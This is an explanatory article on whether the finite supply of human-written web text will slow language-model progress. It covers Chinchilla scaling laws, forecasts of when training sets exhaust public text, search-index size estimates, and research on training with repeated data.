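# Web text as a limit on language-model progress, and whether a larger search index gives a training advantage

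## How models learn from web text, and why the supply might matter

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by running a very large amount of text through it, most of it from web pages, and adjusting the program until its predictions improve. From about 2020, the dependable way to get a better model was to make it bigger and give it more computing power and more text. Companies can buy more computing power, but people write new web pages far more slowly than training runs have grown. Some people therefore worry that progress will slow when the text runs out, and suspect that whoever sees most of the web, presumably Google, has an advantage that nobody else can match.

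### Tokens, prediction and loss

Software first cuts text into tokens, the units a model reads and predicts. A token averages about 0.8 English words, according to Nicola Jones (2024) in *Nature*. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training program then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). The model at the end of this stage, before any later training, is called a base model. Ordinary web pages can be used for pretraining because the correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

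A language model is scored by its loss, also known as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. For example, the sentence "The kettle boiled over." has five tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. After "The", a model might give "kettle" a probability of 0.001, since thousands of words could follow. It might then give 0.2 to "boiled", 0.05 to "over" and 0.5 to the full stop. The negative logarithms are 6.91, 1.61, 3.00 and 0.69, and their average, 3.05, is the loss on that sentence. A model guessing among about 21 equally likely tokens each time would have the same loss. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

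Greene gives some evidence that a low loss does not come just from memorising the training text. The test used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to compress news articles published a year after the models came out. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. The standard tool gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text, while a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 and one with 14 billion needed 0.60. These figures leave out the size of the models, which are vastly larger than the articles, so the method would not save storage overall. But the regularities the models had learned did carry over to text they had never seen, and the larger model had learned more of them.

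### The scaling law

How much text does a model need? The standard answer dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the final losses. Such a formula is a scaling law, and theirs goes by the name of the model they built to test it, Chinchilla:

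L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because language is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, both at a slowing rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

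Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most of any extra budget should go into size. By their estimates, a hundredfold increase in computation calls for only about 3.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and text should grow in about equal proportion, which means ten times as many tokens for the same increase. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Pearce and Song point to a difference in how the teams counted parameters. Hoffmann's team counted the whole model, while Kaplan's left out the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The correction matters here because, under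 the older rule, the supply of text would have been a distant concern.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, 7.6 points higher than Gopher, and did better on the vast majority of other tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one pair of large runs, but the rule of 20 has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. They refitted the law using three interpretations of those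 counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time.

Putting numbers into the formula shows where a shortage of text would bite.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's computation, same text | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.039 | 0.142 | 1.874 |
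| Ten times Chinchilla's computation, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.058 | 0.102 | 1.853 |

If the training text is fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, adding parameters still lowers the loss, but never below 1.835, which is E plus the text penalty. Increasing both parameters and text lowers the loss further on the same budget, and the loss can keep falling toward E. Small differences in loss can matter. The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is less than 0.05, and it accompanied the 7.6-point difference on MMLU.

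An important limitation of the formula is that it cannot separate the effect of more training from the effect of more unique text. Every 2022 run behind it used less than one epoch, meaning one full pass over the training set, so the models saw almost no text twice and D counts both training tokens and unique tokens. Newer laws try to separate the two. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the length of training its own variable and adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training text at the expense of new text. That law reduces to Chinchilla's when text is plentiful and each token appears once. As text gets more expensive, its optimum shifts towards smaller models and more passes over a smaller corpus.

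### Overtraining

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the right ratio only for minimising loss with a given amount of training computation. Most developers also have to run the model afterwards, perhaps for millions of users, and a small model is cheaper to run. So they overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than would minimise loss for the computation spent. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites an extreme case, Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters that Alibaba trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla amount.

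Less extreme versions are now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for 257 base models whose developers state both parameter and training-token counts. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median is 1,040 training tokens per parameter for models with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion. The sample excludes developers who keep their figures secret, including some of the leading laboratories.

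At the median of 1,040 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters trains on about 7.3 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's formula, extrapolated well beyond the runs used to fit it, predicts a loss of 1.968 for this model, which is practically the same as Gopher's even though the model is one fortieth of the size. But overtraining uses up text far faster than the rule of 20 implies, and *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* identifies the supply of useful data as the limit on how far the practice can go.

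By the rule of 20, those 7.3 trillion tokens would suit a model of 364 billion parameters, trained with 52 times the computation. A developer who ran out of new text could therefore still improve its models by making them bigger, but bigger models take more computation to run, which overtraining was meant to avoid. Shayne Longpre, who leads an initiative that audits AI training data, told Jones that adding parameters or computation without adding data tends to make AI slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues go further and state that high-quality text, not compute, now limits pretraining, but their experiments start from that premise and do not test it.

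### Pages fetched, pages indexed, tokens trained on

People arguing about who has the most text often confuse crawlers, search indexes and training corpora. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links, such as Google's Googlebot or OpenAI's GPTBot. A search index is the set of pages a search engine has stored and organised so it can return them in answer to queries. A training corpus is the text left for training after a developer has extracted it from pages, filtered it and removed duplicates.

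A search engine can crawl or index more pages without gaining much useful text for training a language model. Google's guide for website owners treats crawling and indexing as separate stages and guarantees neither for any page. Indexing includes deciding which of several near-identical pages should represent the rest, known as the canonical page. On a page for the general public, Google says its index holds "hundreds of billions of web pages", along with other content. That figure counts pages, which may each hold ten thousand words or only a shop's opening hours. The opening hours are worth indexing because someone will search for them, but they teach a language model almost nothing.

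Building a training corpus does not require a search engine. Various services crawl the web, remove duplicates and filter out material such as pornography. Jones mentions one widely used result, RedPajama, which contains tens of trillions of words. So even if Googlebot fetches more pages than other crawlers, there are several steps between fetching pages and what Google's models learn, and each step can shrink the difference.

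### The data wall argument

The data wall is the point at which progress slows because no further suitable human-written text can be added to pretraining. Spelled out, the argument that developers are heading for it has four premises:

1. Progress in language models needs more pretraining.
2. More pretraining needs more unique text.
3. The supply of suitable human-written text is finite.
4. Nothing else can substitute for that text.

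If all four hold, progress slows once developers have used all the available text, a point the research institute Epoch AI has projected for around 2028. But some of the four are less certain than others. Hardly anyone disputes that the text is finite. Chinchilla doesn't settle whether models need more *unique* text, since a second reading of the same page might do nearly as well as a new page. The claim that nothing can replace new text is the boldest, because it is true only if text written by models, other kinds of data and other kinds of training all fail as substitutes.

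Reinforcement learning is the substitute people mention most. The model makes its own attempts at a task, rather than predicting existing text as it does in pretraining. A grader scores each finished attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely.

The best-known statement of the data wall came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 13 December 2024. He said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power is growing while "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet", according to the Reuters report *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024). *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, published in Computing, quotes him more fully, including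 his description of data as the "fossil fuel of AI".

In the talk, Sutskever asserted that text is finite but rejected the idea that nothing can replace it. By Dastin's account, he suggested that AI could generate new data, or that models could weigh several answers before choosing one, and ended by predicting superintelligent machines. People often mistakenly cite the talk as a prediction that AI would stall.

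Sutskever also did not think that more text would be enough. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he again called the data "very clearly finite", but he also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do. By then he had co-founded Safe Superintelligence and was arguing that the field had returned to an "age of research". That view suits a young laboratory with less computing power than its rivals, though it may still be right.

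### Two rival claims

One argument is that a shortage of web text gives Google an advantage, because its crawler reaches more of the web than its competitors' crawlers do and its models therefore learn from text that the others never see. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever remarked that Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He cited things people say on Twitter as evidence, and even if he is right, the improvement could come from better methods rather than more pages.

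Chinchilla's formula gives a rough estimate of how much more text would help. Doubling D cuts the text penalty by 18%, whatever the starting point. For Chinchilla itself, that lowers the loss by about 0.025, roughly half of its lead over Gopher. A company with twice as much usable text would therefore have a real but beatable advantage, unless its additional pages were unusually good. To get this advantage, it would need twice the text in its training corpus, not just twice the pages in its crawl, and enough computing power to train on all of it.

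The other claim is that reinforcement learning has made the question of web text supply secondary. Sutskever described to Patel a shift from scaling up pretraining to scaling up reinforcement learning, and mentioned reports, again from Twitter, that companies now use more computation for the latter. The amount of computation is a poor measure of progress here because, as Sutskever also pointed out, each long attempt uses a lot of it and yields relatively little learning. Reinforcement learning also has a different supply problem, since pretraining could take in nearly everything, but reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable graders, and somebody has to build them.

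Both claims could be partly true, since reinforcement learning usually starts from a base model. How much a head start in pretraining matters depends on whether it lasts through reinforcement learning or a rival with better tasks can catch up.

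## How much public text exists, and when training would use it up

The forecast that developers will use up public text around 2028 comes from a paper with two very different versions. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The same six researchers rewrote the paper in 2024 and moved the date later. Both times they estimated how much text exists and how fast training sets were growing, then calculated when training would use up the text.

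### Counting the web

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, contained 130 trillion tokens of raw text. They estimated 510 trillion for the indexed web, meaning the pages in search engines' indexes, and 3,100 trillion for the whole web. The whole-web figure is so much larger because most of what people write online is on platforms such as Facebook, which search engines largely can't index.

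The forecast uses the figure of 510 trillion tokens, which depends on an estimate of the size of Google's index. Nobody outside the company can count the pages in the index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred the number from search results, using a method that van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. They measured how common various words are in RefinedWeb, a large public set of cleaned-up web pages. Then they picked 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimate varies somewhat from word to word. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion, which is consistent with Google's own figure of "hundreds of billions". A total of 510 trillion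 tokens across 250 billion pages implies an average of about 2,000 tokens per page.

The result counts behind the estimate are unreliable. Villalobos and colleagues took them from Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results for a word as the ordinary search page does. Using the ordinary counts would have halved the estimate. The method also assumes that words are as common in Google's index as in RefinedWeb. If the web has much less English than the samples suggest, the total could be up to 2.25 times larger. But training sets have been growing so fast that even doubling the stock of text would delay the date it runs out by less than a year.

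Google's index also does not seem to have grown over the past decade, although the number of internet users has. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead links may cancel out new pages, or that Google may keep its index at a fixed size by dropping the pages it values least. If Google does that, some public text lies outside the 510 trillion tokens.

### From 510 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

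Much of the indexed web is not worth training on, but developers can train on the good part more than once. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) adjust for both in *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, and estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They estimate that repetition multiplies the stock by two to five, because experiments had shown that models can train for several epochs without getting much worse.

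The 300 trillion must consist of 60 trillion to 150 trillion unique tokens, each read two to five times. Those unique tokens make up 12% to 29% of the indexed web. So 300 trillion is the right number to compare with the length of a training run, but the web contains at most half that much good text.

### How fast training sets grow

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and combined the results. One projection continues the historical trend, in which training sets grow 2.4-fold each year. The other starts from the expected growth in computing power and applies Chinchilla's rule, so tokens grow with the square root of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, tokens would grow 2.2-fold each year, close to the historical trend. In the combined projection, the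 median year in which training would use the full stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

Meta's Llama 3 makes a convenient worked example, since Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens and released it in April 2024. The full stock is 20 times as large. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the time needed is:

log(300/15) / log(2.4) = 3.4 years

The training set would grow to 36 trillion tokens by April 2025, 86 trillion by April 2026 and 207 trillion by April 2027, and would pass 300 trillion around September 2027. A stock of only 100 trillion tokens would be used up in June 2026, and a stock of 1,000 trillion in early 2029. A tenfold difference in the amount of text therefore changes the date by less than three years.

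The growth rate matters more. Language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's page on dataset trends, and at that rate the same 15 trillion tokens would have reached 300 trillion in the summer of 2026. New writing would postpone the September 2027 date by less than four months if the stock of text grew by about 7% a year, the rate given in the 2022 version of the paper. Human writing may be growing more slowly than that, since more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship, according to a Pew finding reported in The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026).

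Overtraining would use up the text sooner. On a fixed computing budget the model shrinks as the text grows, so five times as many tokens per parameter requires only √5, or 2.2, times as much text, which is about one year's growth in training data. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much text, or 2.6 years' growth. These shifts match the dates given by Villalobos and colleagues, 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for a hundredfold. They chose those levels using a simple model of a developer's profits, in which customers buy more when a language model is better or cheaper. Heavy overtraining is profitable if customers care a great deal about both quality and price. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was about tenfold overtrained.

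Developers have since made many large models sparse, which has a similar effect. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the Chinchilla-optimal region for its sparse design is 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, five to ten times the usual 20. Even without overtraining, a developer using such a design would need two to three times as much text for the same computation.

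Villalobos and colleagues expect progress to continue for a time after developers have used all the public text. They estimate that training ever larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens could improve them as much as a hundredfold increase in computation would with unlimited text. That would allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau, and they expect developers to find substitutes for new text by then.

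### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

In their 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues counted much less text as high-quality. They found that books, scientific papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the better datasets developers were then training on, and that selected web text made up most of the rest. They estimated that digitised books contain 0.6 trillion to 1.8 trillion words, scientific papers 0.6 trillion to 1 trillion, and public code the equivalent of 0.3 trillion to 4.2 trillion. Scaling up from those totals, they put the high-quality stock at about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. Their median date for using it up was 2024.

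Two findings from 2023 undermined that estimate. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could be better for training than curated collections, which raised the estimate of the high-quality stock about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models could benefit from training on the same text more than once, which added the factor of two to five. Ten trillion tokens multiplied by both factors comes to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the new figure.

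The estimated growth of training sets rose from 1.7-fold a year in the 2022 paper to 2.4-fold in the revision, which alone would have made the projected date earlier. The whole delay therefore came from a higher estimate of the usable supply, and nearly all of that increase came from new findings about how to use existing text. The date could change again, in either direction, if developers learn that they can use more or less of the web than they thought.

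### Both forecasts in December 2026

The 2022 forecast was roughly right about when training sets would outgrow its estimate of the stock of high-quality text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, already more than the estimated 9 trillion. A year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, well above the 17 trillion at the top of the paper's range. But developers had not run out of text, because text outside the old definition of high quality also proved useful.

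The 2024 forecast is harder to evaluate because the range of years it gave has only just begun. Disclosed training sets kept up with the projected growth for a year and then fell behind.

| Model | Date | Disclosed tokens | Llama 3's set growing 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 27 trillion |
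| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 45 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 48 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 33.6 trillion | 100 trillion |

The V4 models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek fit the same pattern, each trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. At the projected growth rate, training sets would have reached about 155 trillion tokens by December 2026. Qwen3's training set is still the largest of these disclosed sets, but its 36 trillion tokens are only 12% of the estimated stock.

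One possible explanation is that good text was already getting scarce. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) cites the increasingly limited supply of high-quality human data. Developers may also have chosen to use additional computing power for reinforcement learning, or the largest training sets may be secret. The disclosed totals are not enough to show which explanation is right.

Computing power is closer to the forecast's schedule. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In the 2024 forecast, a compute-optimal model would use up the stock at about 5 × 10^28, a hundred times more. If computing power grows fivefold a year, training runs will reach that level in 2028, just under three years after Grok 4's release in mid-2025. This assumes that developers keep putting most of the additional computing power into pretraining on new text, an assumption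 that the disclosed token counts do little to support.

It is also unclear how much the remaining text would improve models. Chinchilla's formula, extrapolated far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, predicts that going from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.026, roughly what Chinchilla would have gained from doubling its training text. Developers might therefore stop well before they use all the text.

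#### What laboratories no longer disclose

The most important figures for checking the forecast, the training-set sizes of leading models, are missing. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had given no dataset size for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's list of training-set sizes, which runs to August 2025, includes no Google model after PaLM 2 (May 2023) and no Anthropic models. Anyone who argues that Google's search index gives it more training text therefore has no recent figure from Google to support the claim.

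The list does have one very large entry for OpenAI, 150 trillion tokens for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which would be half of the estimated stock. But OpenAI said only that it had used trillions of tokens. The entry seems to have been calculated from the computation used for training. Epoch AI estimates 4.9 × 10^24 operations, and dividing that by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives about 160 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning or inefficient training would make that result too high, so the entry is weak evidence that anyone has trained on that much text.

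Developers that disclose how much text they trained on often say little about its contents. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's technical report gives a total of 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model but names no datasets or licence sources. NVIDIA's page for the same model lists the size only as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens" and DeepSeek's collection method as "Undisclosed".

Some totals include a lot of synthetic text. The American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, and according to VentureBeat it used over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Microsoft AI's figure is the clearest recent measure of human-made text. The company pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-made material, left out synthetic text and tried to remove AI-written pages. A later stage added 3.55 trillion tokens focused on science, mathematics and code. So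 at least one developer could still find about 30 trillion tokens of human material in 2026, counting any repeats.

### The shortage of Chinese text

A worldwide total also doesn't show how much the amount of text varies by language. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to W3Techs figures cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If Chinese had the same 1.3% share of the indexed web's tokens, there would be less than 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering. This is a rough estimate because W3Techs counts websites rather than words.

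Much Chinese writing is inside apps rather than on the public web. Stan notes that WeChat and Douyin, China's dominant messaging and short-video apps, do not share data with outside developers. This hurts independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot more than Tencent and ByteDance, which own the apps and also build models. Chinese publishers are also adding bans on AI training. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets for manufacturing, healthcare, finance and other sectors by 2028.

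Some Chinese experts warn that the shortage of Chinese text could hold the country back as much as American export controls on chips. There is some reason to doubt that. Alibaba's training set of 36 trillion tokens is more than five times the rough estimate for all Chinese text on the indexed web, so most of it must have come from other languages, other sources or repetition. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek put more emphasis on multilingual data for V4. A Chinese laboratory can use English pages to teach a model mathematics, programming and most science. The shortage should matter more for subjects that people mainly write about in Chinese, such as local law, business practice and everyday life, where more English text won't help.

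### Private text, images and video

Both forecasts are about public text. Closed platforms and messaging apps hold much more, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000 trillion tokens in each. For Facebook, they assumed that 3 billion users each write one post and five comments a month, which gives 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. They divided that by Facebook's share of web traffic to estimate the total on all closed platforms, did the same for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, and averaged the results. They trust these figures only to within a factor of ten.

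If developers added all of this private text, training would use up the supply about a year and a half later. Adding it would not refute any premise of the data wall argument, because private text is also human-written and finite. Villalobos and colleagues also doubted that developers would use it at scale, because doing so would violate users' privacy and the text is split among rival companies.

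Developers seem to be looking beyond the public web. DonanımHaber's *İnternette veri tükendi, yapay zekâ e-postalara yöneldi*, a Turkish news report from August 2026, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reaching the limit of public web data and that demand for companies' internal messages, e-mails and meeting records is soaring. Neither company publishes the figures that would confirm this. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 report on the used-book trade, says that AI companies have been ordering between 1,000 and 1 million old books at a time. At 100,000 words a book, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the estimated stock. Buying that many books makes sense only if they are much better than ordinary web pages or contain things the web lacks.

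Images and video are a more serious challenge to the argument, which assumes that nothing can substitute for human-written text. That assumption is false if models can learn the same things from images and video. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred. This puts the world's images at a few hundred trillion tokens and its online video at around a quadrillion. Multiplying their inputs for video gives about four quadrillion, but even that would delay full use by only about two and a half years at the paper's growth rate.

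Those tokens may not be as useful for training as text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and another kind of data helped somewhat with both, but they could not say how much text a given amount of video replaces. Moonshot still trained *Kimi-K2.5* on about 15 trillion further tokens of mixed images and text, nearly as many as it had used for the original Kimi K2. Video is also easier to produce in large amounts than text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds.

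## What happens when a model reads the same text again

A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text again. Chinchilla's formula cannot predict how well that works, because it counts repeated tokens as fresh ones. With U unique tokens and m epochs, the formula's token count is D = mU, so it gives the same loss for 100 million tokens read 64 times as for 6.4 billion fresh tokens.

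### The four-epoch result

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to measure how repeating text affects performance. In their main comparison, they kept the model and the total number of training tokens the same but replaced some of the fresh text with repeats. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes, or epochs, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Smaller models, tested on 19 language tasks, also scored about the same with up to four epochs and got worse after that. Four epochs became a common rule of thumb for how many times to repeat training text.

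To put this into a scaling law, they replaced D with effective data, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(m − 1)/R*))

The formula assumes that each reading teaches the model a fixed fraction of what it has not yet learned from the text, so the value of successive readings falls at a rate set by the constant R*. The team estimated R* at 15.4, which makes each reading worth about 6% less than the one before. Four readings are then worth 3.7 sets of fresh text of the same size, 16 readings are worth 10.6 and 64 are worth 16.1. More readings cannot raise the total above 16.4.

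In this formula, the value of a repeated token can fall to zero but never below it. Yet repetition did make some of the team's models worse. In runs of 44 epochs, for example, the loss started rising partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit, arguing that a developer can stop training when the loss stops falling. That is reasonable, but it means a developer cannot use the formula to predict how many epochs would be too many.

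### When repetition starts to do harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the runs that overfitted. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and found that the 2023 formula predicted losses that were too low after many epochs. Their own law goes back to Chinchilla's formula, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

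L = E + A/N^α + B/(mU)^β + P × (m − 1) × N/U

Each extra epoch lowers the third term and raises the fourth, the penalty for repetition. The penalty is larger when the model is large relative to its text, because a model with spare parameters can memorise the text. P is a fitted coefficient that measures how much repetition raises the loss under a given training method. This version accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the team's multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. A fuller version, with the penalty P × (m − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, accounts for 99%. In those runs δ was about 1.7, so each additional epoch increased the penalty by more than the one before.

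The table compares the 2023 law with the fuller 2026 law for an example model with 1 billion parameters and 100 million unique training tokens, about what filtering leaves of one web collection's text in Basque or Slovenian. Both laws use constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 team's published runs, including runs of up to 64 epochs.

| Readings | Training tokens | Loss if all tokens were fresh | Loss under the 2023 law | Loss under the 2026 law |
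|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 6.62 | 6.62 | 6.62 |
| 4 | 400 million | 4.83 | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 3.79 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| 64 | 6.4 billion | 3.17 | 3.59 | 4.47 |

The two laws predict almost the same loss at four readings, where repeated text does nearly as well as fresh text. At 64 readings, the 2023 law predicts that the model is still improving slowly, while the 2026 law predicts that it is worse than it was at 16 readings, despite four times the computation. The lowest loss the 2026 law predicts for this model is 4.03, at about 24 readings.

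Smaller models tolerate more repetition. For a model with 146 million parameters trained on the same text, the 2026 law predicts that about 70 readings is best. The 2023 team found that 59 readings worked best for its models of that size.

The laws also differ on how to use a fixed computing budget. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once the budget is big enough. The 2026 team tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens. Following the 2023 law, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven epochs and got a loss of 2.96. Following the new law, they trained one with 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs and got 2.88 with the same computation. The older recommendation seems to have come from the basic Chinchilla terms, which the 2023 team had taken from DeepMind's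 experiments. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted those terms to the 2023 team's own runs, the older law also favoured larger models.

### Getting more out of a fixed amount of text

The harm from repetition depends partly on the training settings, of which the most important seems to be weight decay. Weight decay is a form of regularisation (a measure against overfitting) that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a pattern fades unless the text keeps reinforcing it. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty coefficient P by about 70%.

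For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, their fitted laws predict that strong weight decay is slightly worse than the usual setting after four readings but much better after 16. The predicted loss under the usual setting is 3.90 after one reading, 3.30 after four and 3.41 after 16. Under the strong setting, it is 3.90, 3.33 and 3.18. Strong weight decay has no benefit when text is plentiful, since it raised the lowest achievable loss at every computing budget the team examined for single-epoch training.

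*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. The team trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay, the largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs, or passes through the text. The team then tuned weight decay as well, and the best values for the two largest models were more than 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, loss fell steadily as models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 under the usual weight decay.

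Averaging the predictions of several models, known as ensembling, lowered the loss further. Each model started with different random weights and read the same text in a different order. Three models of 300 million parameters reached a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single regularised model of any size. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in a text, and separately trained models learn different ones. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size could grow without limit.

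Data efficiency measures these gains by how many times as much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. The predicted limits are 2.29 for a single regularised model and 5.17 for ensembles. The models actually trained reached 2.09 and 3.75, which are the better guide to what the methods have achieved.

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, avoids most of that computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the same size. Even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, the student outperformed it.

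The paper's largest figure, a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, is less convincing. It comes from further training Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. But about two-fifths of the ensemble's improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens was trained without that change.

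In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain that adds to the effect of weight decay. Their model trains on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, and predicts the next token both times. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised details. With 100 million unique tokens, the method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. At 200 million to 400 million tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as 1.3 times the unique text would, though it takes more computation.

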